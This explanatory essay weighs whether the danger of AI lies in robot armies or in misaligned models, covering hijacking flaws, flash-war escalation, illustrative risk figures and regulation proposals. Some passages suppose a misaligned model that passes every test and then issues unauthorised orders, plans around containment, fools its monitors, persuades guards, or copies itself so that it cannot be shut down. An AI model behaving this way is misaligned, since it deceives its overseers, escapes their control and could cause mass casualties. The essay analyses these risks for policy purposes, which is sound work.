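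They think individual criminals could cause at most a single mass-casualty event, organised groups could cause several, and a state could wage something like a general war. A hijacker seeking the largest scale would look for a weakness that many robots share. In their words, an attacker might be "one software update or hack away" from acting anywhere the robots work.

Robots on sale today have had weaknesses of this kind. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw let anyone within range take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. This is good evidence that an attack using a single flaw can spread through a fleet, though Bluetooth's short range would slow it.

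Military equipment usually has better protection, but not always. In 2009 American forces found that insurgents in Iraq had been using $26 software to watch unencrypted video from Predator drones, though they couldn't steer the drones. Someone who hijacked a robot army would have a much easier time than someone who stole delivery vans, because the robots would already have weapons and a network for coordinating them.

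AI may also make robots easier to hack. Amodei noted at the start of 2026 that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened on a large scale, and AI agents broke into more systems during the year. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, provided they install the fixes. Vermeer and colleagues themselves think that robots' benefits will outweigh their risks in most settings, and that using existing security practices properly could deal with much of the problem.

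### Malfunction and runaway escalation

A robot army could cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) warned of "mass fratricide", in which a fault or a hack makes large numbers of weapons attack their own side. A fault may be present in every autonomous weapon of the same type, whereas a soldier who makes a mistake is usually the only one making it at that moment.

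The harm from such a fault is roughly the number of robots multiplied by how often each one attacks and how long it takes someone to stop them. One robot that attacks a wrong target every minute for ten minutes hits ten targets, and 10,000 robots doing the same hit 100,000. A person supervising each attack may stop them within a few seconds, but without supervision they could continue until they run out of ammunition.

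Testing doesn't always find these faults. Scharre describes eight American F-22 fighter jets whose onboard computers shut down when the jets crossed the international date line on the way to their first deployment in the Pacific. The software couldn't cope with the change of date, and the pilots got home by following their tanker aircraft. Engineers knew that the date line existed, and an enemy would look for weaknesses that are much less obvious.

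Automated weapons have also killed people on their own side. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The crews could override the system, but they had seconds to decide whether to trust it. These accidents were small for a war, partly because each battery guards a limited area.

Fast systems on opposing sides could do more damage by reacting to each other. Scharre compares the danger to a "flash crash" in the stock market, where trading programs respond to one another's sales faster than people can follow. In the best-known case, on 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The fall stopped after a Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Scharre pointed out in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign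 Policy, 2018) that battlefields have no such automatic pause, so nothing would halt a "flash war".

This sort of exchange would grow if each side's software answered every attack with more force than the attack used. If each reply is *k* times as forceful as the attack it answers, after *n* replies the fighting is *k*^*n* times as intense as at the start.

| Force of each reply | After 5 replies | After 10 replies |
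|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.8 | 0.33 times | 0.11 times |
| *k* = 1 | The same | The same |
| *k* = 1.5 | 7.6 times | 58 times |

With *k* at 0.8 a skirmish dies down, while at 1.5 it grows into a major battle. Whether anyone can intervene depends on how fast the replies come. Ten replies take five minutes at 30 seconds each, but two and a half days if officers need six hours to approve each one, which gives leaders time to telephone each other. This escalation could happen without either model being misaligned, since both could be following a sensible-looking instruction to answer attacks firmly.

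People sometimes stop an escalation by doubting their equipment. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have made the same judgement reliably. A modern language model could probably generate Petrov's reasons, but nobody has enough data on real surprise attacks to test how often its answer would be right.

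Physical distance puts some limits on a flash war. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an exchange of missiles would probably take several hours, and a ground invasion at least days, however fast the computers were. Runaway escalation is therefore most likely in cyberattacks and between forces that are already close together, such as ships and drones near a disputed island. Scharre also said there aren't really any historical examples of accidental wars, and he doubts that a collision between drones would start one unless a leader was looking for an excuse. He worries more that a series of such incidents would make it harder for leaders to back out of a crisis.

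### A misaligned model in control

The model running the army could also have aims of its own. It might behave well in every test, wait until the force was large and needed few human crews, and then start giving unauthorised orders. It wouldn't have to hack anything, since the army would already have connected it to the robots.

A misaligned model could be harder to stop than a coup leader or a software fault. A coup leader needs sleep and can lose allies, and a fault doesn't change its behaviour to avoid repair. A capable model could plan around the measures meant to contain it. If the army used the same model to check for suspicious behaviour, the check might not work at all.

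A robot army would also weaken the protection people get from being needed as workers, because an AI that still needed them could use the robots to force them to keep working. The army would not make the AI self-sufficient, so it would still have a reason to keep many people alive, but they would have much less chance of resisting.

Even if a perfectly aligned model ran the army, misaligned AI could still be a danger. Vermeer and colleagues include a rogue AI among the possible hijackers. In that case the army's own model might work as intended, so the danger comes from weak security and counts as seizure by an outsider.

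### An example with numbers

Suppose a country has a robot army that meets all five conditions. These invented figures give the chance of each kind of catastrophe over ten years:

- Bad orders from the owner or a small group: 2%
- Seizure by an outsider: 1%
- Malfunction or runaway escalation: 1%
- A misaligned model in control: 2%

If the four risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 94.1%, which leaves a 5.9% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the developers could guarantee that the model was aligned, the last risk would disappear, and the total would fall by only about a third, to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 4.0%. If the country kept the army for 50 years at that risk per decade, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 18%, even with an aligned model.

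In this example, changing the army could reduce the total risk more than changing the model. Splitting up the control channel, for instance, might make every kind of catastrophe harder to cause. If it halved all four risks, the total would fall to 3.0%, even with the original model.

The result depends on the invented figures, and many people who study AI risk would put the chance of a misaligned model far above 2%. At 20%, the total would be 23%, and guaranteeing alignment would remove more than four-fifths of it. The remaining 4.0% is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the model's aims.

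The risks probably aren't independent either. A leader planning a coup might remove safeguards that stop the robots obeying illegal orders, and those safeguards might also have restrained a misaligned model. If catastrophes tend to share causes like this, the total risk could range from 2%, when the smaller risks arise only alongside a larger one, to 5.9%. Guaranteeing alignment might then make less difference, because without the safeguards, the leader's orders could still cause a disaster.

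The calculation also weights all catastrophes equally. A dictator usually wants subjects to rule, and a malfunctioning army eventually runs out of ammunition. A misaligned model might have no use for people once it no longer needed their work, so even a smaller chance of that outcome could matter more than larger chances of the others.

### What could stop a real army from meeting the conditions

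Militaries seldom buy just one kind of robot. They use many suppliers, and their navies and air forces often choose different equipment from their ground troops. If a military had similar numbers of ten designs with completely separate software, a fault in one design would affect about a tenth of the robots. But designs that look different may run the same flight software or take orders from the same model. Militaries also like common equipment because it simplifies training and spare parts, so variety may shrink as robot forces grow.

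Jamming can cut robots off from whoever gives the orders, as it often does in Ukraine, but it works less well against robots that can finish an attack by themselves. Scharre thinks some people will stay close to the front to control robots over short distances, because long-range links are hard to protect. Those people could still refuse orders, though there might be far fewer of them than in an army of soldiers.

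Robots' limited endurance is probably the best protection at the moment. Ukraine's remote-controlled gun robot needed servicing about every two days. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that production, transport and maintenance still physically limit drone forces, but he expects autonomy to favour much larger numbers. Limited endurance would protect people less if robots could repair one another. A country that automated its power plants and factories would be developing much of the technology an army needs to do without mechanics.

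Amodei doubts that rivals' own robots or the threat of nuclear retaliation would be enough to stop a robot army. He argues that drones could hold off such an army only if a comparably powerful AI designed and directed them, and that the country with the best AI could extend its lead by using it to build even better AI. He also thinks a very capable AI might find hidden nuclear submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. Even if nuclear weapons still worked, an attacker might bet that nobody would use them against drones.

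Scharre is much more sceptical about a disarming first strike. An attacker would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at the same time, then shoot down any missiles fired by those it missed. This is a strong reason to expect deterrence to survive for now, though it has little bearing on whether a country would use nuclear weapons to stop an invasion by robots.

There may also be time to prepare. In late 2025, Scharre expected isolated use of autonomous weapons within five to ten years, small swarms in perhaps 15 to 20, and warfare too fast for people to manage in 30 or 40. He thought the biggest obstacle would be slow adoption by armies. His dates may be too late, because Ukrainian units were already using very small swarms, and he said the pace of AI progress kept surprising him.

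Most of these protections are weaker when a government turns robots on its own people. The robots can return to nearby workshops to recharge, and they use a radio network that the government controls. Protesters usually don't have jammers or air defences. Rival countries might deter an invasion but be unwilling to fight over repression in another country. Amodei similarly argues that if several powers had equally good AI, none could conquer the others, but each could still control its own population.

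## Would the threat then lie with the robots and not with the AI?

The threat would lie only partly with the robots. A robot army would be dangerous under almost any controller, so preventing one would protect people from much more than misaligned AI. But a capable model could help someone build a robot army, or seize one, and it could also do serious harm without one.

### The argument that the robots are the danger

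The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model with no machines of its own can affect the world only through people and systems that obey it.
2. A robot army gives lethal force to whoever or whatever controls it.
3. Such an army would be dangerous under almost any controller, including a perfectly obedient model.
4. So people should try to prevent the army, not the model.

Lee defended a view close to this in 2023, in a discussion with readers of his newsletter. He thought people could well be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He didn't think they should try to prevent hostile AI from existing. He wanted to keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure, though he admitted that people might lack the discipline to do so with weapons.

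In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (July 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote that AI "cannot physically hunt us". They thought autonomous weapons of mass destruction would be dangerous "with or without superintelligent AI", and that a flawed, fairly stupid AI was more likely to cause a disaster with them than a superintelligent one. Their example was the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which follows fixed instructions on a tape. They also denied that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, they noted, the spread of plants probably changed the atmosphere enough to help kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

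In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier also doubted that AI would cause human extinction, although he had just signed a public statement about that risk. In a 2018 book he had written that autonomous weapons already posed most of the risks people feared from robot soldiers. He worries about AI and robotics because they affect the physical world directly and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same kind. For example, a thief who finds a flaw in a car's software may get every car of that model, rather than the single car he would get by picking a lock. A class break is one way that a shared control channel can fail, and it can happen without a clever AI.

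Schneier expected people to see new security risks coming, because moderately troublesome machines would appear before really dangerous ones. Class breaks are a reason to doubt this. A fleet with a hidden flaw works normally until someone exploits it, so years of safe operation are little help in predicting what will happen when someone does.

The second and third premises are sound for an army that meets the five conditions. The first premise is true but not very reassuring, because a general or a president also acts only through people and systems that obey. Millions of people already take instructions from software, including warehouse workers who pack the items listed on a screen and drivers who follow a navigation app.

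The premise also risks being true of everything, because every violent death involves something physical, whoever planned it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) criticised a similar argument, that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings. Anyone who traces a disaster back far enough will find a human failing, so the claim does little to help people decide what to fix.

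The conclusion doesn't follow either, because even if a robot army would be dangerous with any model, a model could still be dangerous without one. Amodei fears an army of drones, but he begins his account of AI's risks by defining how capable a model would have to be to worry him.

### Can a language model direct a robot?

It would be much easier to treat robots and AI as separate problems if language models had no way to control robots. Smith argued that they had none in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, written in early 2023. He listed extermination by robots among the ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, but said a language model could give instructions only to people, because robots don't act by reading text. He thought any AI in charge of weapons would be a different kind of program that worked with numbers, and that progress in chatbots wouldn't make that risk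 worse.

This claim was outdated within months. Google researchers had already shown in 2022 that a language model could choose which of a robot's ready-made skills to use next. In July 2023, Google DeepMind announced RT-2, a model that wrote a robot's movements as strings of numbers, the same way it wrote words. π0.7 and GPT-6 Astra have since controlled physical robots too. Robot movements turned out to be enough like a language for the same methods to work on them, as did computer code, which Smith later admitted overlooking.

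A company that improves its general model may now improve its robots too, which makes it harder to restrict robots while letting models advance freely. General models have affected weapons less so far, since the drones in Ukraine would be just as deadly without them.

Another argument in Smith's 2023 post has held up better. He imagined a chatbot in control of nuclear weapons, with an officer asking Bing whether to launch. He thought people that careless would probably find an easier way to destroy themselves. He also argued that if a chatbot could talk people into releasing a terrible weapon, a cult leader or a despot would eventually do the same. He wanted governments to protect the command of weapons against human madness and error instead of slowing down AI.

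That is good advice for a robot army, because requiring two officers to confirm every order works against plotters, hackers and rogue models. But it takes too little account of how many people an AI could approach. Suppose one guard in 10,000 would give in to a stranger's persuasion. Someone who approaches 20 guards has a 0.2% chance of success, while a model that approaches 10,000 has a 63% chance. Smith would presumably reply that people would notice. He thought a rogue chatbot would almost certainly persuade people to do smaller harmful things first, which would alert everyone. If a model approached 10,000 guards, many would surely report it. The model would do best if it could work out in advance which few guards to try.

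### Four cases

The table compares an aligned model with a misaligned one, with and without a robot army that meets all five conditions. "Aligned" here means that the model does what its developers and users intend, even when a user intends harm.

| | No robot army | Robot army |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | People can misuse it, for example for hacking or to help make a biological weapon, but human soldiers and police still control most of the force | A ruler can order a massacre, a hacker can take over, or a fault can turn the robots on people |
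| Misaligned model | It has to persuade, pay, deceive or hack before it can use force, though it may do great harm in other ways | It can use force as soon as it stops obeying |

The threat would lie with both the robots and the AI. A misaligned model makes things worse with or without an army, and the army adds to the danger whichever model runs it.

A robot army would mainly make harm possible, and something else would set it off. Dry grass makes a wildfire possible in the same way, and lightning, a cigarette or an arsonist can start one. Once a robot army existed, any of the four routes to catastrophe could set off the harm. Preventing the army would protect people against all four, which is the best argument for concentrating on robots.

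A misaligned model without a robot army could try to do harm some other way, or it could wait for people to build the robots. Aligning the model would therefore prevent harm that it could do in many ways, including with a robot army.

Each danger can also make the other worse. A misaligned model could encourage its government to build more robots. And a government in an arms race may install a model before anyone has tested it properly, which makes it more likely that a misaligned model will be in command.

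Some invented numbers can illustrate what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the leading model has a 20% chance of being misaligned. With a robot army, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years is 4% if the model is aligned and 40% if it is misaligned. Without an army, the chance is 1% if the model is aligned. The chance with a misaligned model and no army is the hardest to guess, so the table uses both 10% and 30%.

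| What people do | Total risk if that danger is 10% | Total risk if that danger is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Build the army and hope the model is aligned | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Prevent the army but not misalignment | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Build the army with a model they know is aligned | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Prevent both | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Preventing the army helps more than guaranteeing alignment at 10%, the two help equally at 16%, and guaranteeing alignment helps more at 30%. So someone should worry mostly about the robots if they think a misaligned model would be nearly helpless without an army, and mostly about the model if they think it could soon get an army or wouldn't need one.

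### What could a misaligned model do without an army?

An AI could try to build a robot army. Lee considered this in 2023, imagining an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. Almost everywhere in the rich world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the boss and hear what the factory was for. The workers would realize they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. If the AI built on a deserted Pacific island instead, it would first need ports and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make a lot of small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

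This is a strong argument against a secret robot army, but a much weaker one against an army that a government builds openly, with permits, a budget and willing workers. A model could help design those robots, write their software, and wait. Lee's obstacles also wouldn't stop a model from hijacking robots that people had already bought, as in the attack on the Californian ports that Vermeer and colleagues imagined.

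Richards and colleagues expected several "checkpoints" at which people could intervene before anything like this happened. Governments would have to build the weapons, for example, and companies would have to automate the economy. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints would work once an AI was superintelligent. It could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion and break into military networks through flaws nobody else knew about, so it wouldn't need anyone to give it weapons. It could also copy itself widely and become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would hurt everyone.

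Most of this follows from their definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. An AI like that might well get past the checkpoints. But a model only slightly cleverer than the best people could fail at several of these steps and might get caught.

Lee makes a similar point in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He takes seriously the idea that AI will surpass human intelligence, and he agrees that nobody can design a model to follow human values reliably. The weakest step, in his view, is the claim that such an AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone. He gives several reasons:

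- Battles, elections and living things are too complicated for anyone to predict without slow experiments.
- Chess players start with equal pieces, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.
- Intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge.
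- People could ask other AIs for help. A rogue AI would have to outwit people who were taking advice from the second-best AI, which might be only a few months behind.

The point about resources is the most convincing, but it depends on people following Lee's advice from 2023. A government that put a model in charge of a robot army would give it the resources it lacked. Advice from the second-best AI would still be useful, but it wouldn't disarm the robots.

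Some harms don't require robot soldiers, including the engineered disease that Smith fears most. In Noahpinion he imagined a terrorist getting an AI to design deadly viruses and then hack into automated laboratories to make them. He cited a study in which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on difficult questions about laboratory problems, while virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. The study used a written test, which doesn't show whether the model could do the laboratory work. A ban on robot armies wouldn't prevent an attack like the one Smith imagined, but limits on automated laboratories might. That gives some support to the broader worry about AI that can act on the physical world.

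Lee's readers suggested less deadly examples. An AI that took over a big online retailer's warehouse could ship goods wherever it liked, while the workers packed them as usual. An AI that controlled a popular map service could send thousands of cars into traffic jams or keep people away from polling stations. Lee found these examples interesting but had trouble seeing how an AI would get from traffic jams to ruling the world. He is probably right that this kind of control wouldn't be enough by itself, but it would be much more useful to a person or an AI already attempting a coup.

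### Is it cheaper to restrict robots or to align AI?

One reader objected that Lee played down the risk of AI but proposed a remedy that would require a huge sacrifice. The reader compared keeping AI out of the physical world to avoiding car accidents by giving up cars, because people would lose most of what robots could do for them. If researchers could align AI instead, people could use robots safely. The reader accepted that alignment might prove too hard and was willing to consider Lee's plan in that case.

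This exaggerates what Lee proposed. He wanted to keep AI out of weapons and key infrastructure, but it could still drive taxis and fold laundry. His two restrictions also have very different drawbacks. Keeping AI out of weapons would do the public little direct harm, though it might cause a country to lose a war. Keeping it out of infrastructure would mean giving up faster repairs and cheaper power, and people would have to keep working next to live wires.

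The costs are also hard to compare because nobody knows what alignment would cost and nobody can yet prove that it has worked, whereas an inspector can at least see whether a robot carries a gun.

The reader's plan would also delay restrictions until after alignment had failed, which might be too late. Vermeer and colleagues argue that governments should start now, because changing designs and standards is relatively easy and cheap while the robot industry is young. Once millions of homes and businesses rely on general-purpose robots, a government would find it much harder to take them away.

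Competition makes any restriction harder. Swoboda and colleagues note that none of the leading AI companies joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Smith expects economic pressure to remove people from every process that can run without them. Armies face even more pressure, since a country that gives up robots has to trust its rivals to do the same, and years of UN talks have produced no binding rules. But a company racing its rivals may also cut short its checks on whether its model is aligned, so competition is no reason to prefer alignment to restricting robots.

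### Would limits on robots be enough?

Vermeer and colleagues have the most detailed proposals. They want companies to design robots for safety from the start, and governments to set security rules and ban some combinations of abilities. Their main principle, taken from computer security, is that a robot should have only the features its job requires, and anyone who wants to add more should have to justify it. This limits the harm a robot can do if it is hijacked. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can do much less than a humanoid.

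They therefore favour specialised robots over general-purpose ones. That might be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds if, as Lee argued in his interview with Cotra, specialised machines are usually cheaper anyway. The main loss would be robots for the odd jobs that specialised machines can't do, such as getting at a valve behind a pump. Those jobs also keep people indispensable to AI, so limiting general-purpose robots would prolong the protection that this gives people.

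The table lists some of the rules that Vermeer and colleagues suggest governments could consider, along with a weakness of each.

| Rule | What it would make harder | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each robot's strength, speed and computing power | Using a hijacked robot for violence | Some useful jobs need strength and speed |
| Keep highly general AI out of robots' controllers | A model using robots for its own aims | Leading robot companies already build on broad models |
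| Block wireless signals, except from authorised people | Hijacking from a distance | Someone could steal or misuse the authorised access |
| Install updates only by cable, at approved charging stations | Hijacking through a false update | An attacker who corrupts the official update still reaches every robot |
| Make robots obey signals to keep away from places such as refineries | Attacks on dangerous sites | An attacker might disable the receiver |
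| Ban weapons on civilian robots | Private robot armies | A hijacked delivery van can still carry explosives |

Some of these rules can conflict. Vermeer and colleagues want to close robots to most wireless signals, but they also want an encrypted channel through which authorised people can take over a robot that goes wrong. If the same people could use that channel on every robot, it would be the kind of shared control channel that makes a robot army dangerous. Giving each site its own keys would reduce that risk but make it slower to stop all the robots in an emergency.

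Updates involve a similar trade-off. If a million robots charge every night, a corrupted update could reach nearly all of them within a day, even if it could only be delivered through the charging cable. If the maker sent each update to 1% of the robots and waited a week, only 10,000 would have it if an obvious fault appeared during that week. But urgent security fixes would then take at least a week to reach the rest, and the delay wouldn't catch malicious code that did nothing until a set date.

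Limiting a robot's onboard computing power does little if the model controlling it runs on cloud servers, as Gemini Robotics 2.5 does. Blocking wireless signals would cut the robot off from those servers, but it would also stop many of the best current robots from working unless they were connected by cable.

Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run a very capable model. They would consider banning such robots in some sensitive places and regulating them carefully elsewhere. They would keep even specialised robots out of military command centres and the Oval Office. But they don't think broad bans are likely to be desirable or feasible, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They found few, if any, restrictions without a real economic cost.

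Enforcement would be difficult too. Some people would break the rules, and a law-abiding company might build a robot that met the legal definition but defeated the law's purpose. An inspector who checked ten robots every working day would check about 2,500 a year, so inspecting 10 million robots annually would take about 4,000 inspectors. Someone could also change a robot's software the day after an inspection. Checking designs and factories would take far fewer people, but it would miss changes owners made later.

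Lee's readers proposed simpler rules. One suggested banning robots with enough dexterity to repair power lines and replace servers, so that AI would still need people. The ban would also protect jobs, which might win it support from people who don't worry about AI takeover. But it would do little to prevent a robot army, because shooting takes much less dexterity than repairing a server. The same reader expected law-abiding countries to defeat any rogue state's dexterous robots with big, clumsy ones that were good at blowing things up, so those countries would need a robot army of their own.

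Another reader would allow dexterous repair robots as long as an operator at the site controlled them and nobody could reach them over the internet. Each operator could control up to ten robots, and only an officer could control police or military robots. Ten million repair robots would need a million operators on every shift. That would be expensive, but a million people could then refuse an order. The arrangement would protect people less if the operators took instructions from an AI through an earpiece, since they might not notice when those instructions turned harmful. The rule for armed robots would also need a limit on how many one officer could control.

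The first reader replied that a rule has to work worldwide, so other countries must be able to spot violations. A wireless link is easy to hide inside a robot, while human-level dexterity is much easier to see. Limits on dexterity would therefore be easier to check than limits on wireless links, and so would limits on the number of robots. But countries would have a strong incentive to cheat. If each worker could supervise only ten robots, a country that ignored the rule could build up its industry much faster than one that followed it.

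All of these proposals are weakest on government armies, which give the best reason to think the threat lies with the robots. Vermeer and colleagues would ban civilians from having armed, generally capable robots but accept that armies might have them. The readers' rules would still let armies have clumsy fighting robots, or robots under an officer's command. Any of these plans could therefore allow a government to build a robot army that would be dangerous whatever AI model ran it.

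Governments could limit their own robot armies without giving up useful civilian robots. They could split the control channels, keep human crews, cap the number of armed robots, or maintain a separate force that could disable them. A country might do some of this because a robot army also threatens the government that owns it. Getting rivals to do the same would be harder. Governments can count warships and large factories by satellite, but small drones are easy to hide, and satellite images can't show whether a person still has to approve each attack.
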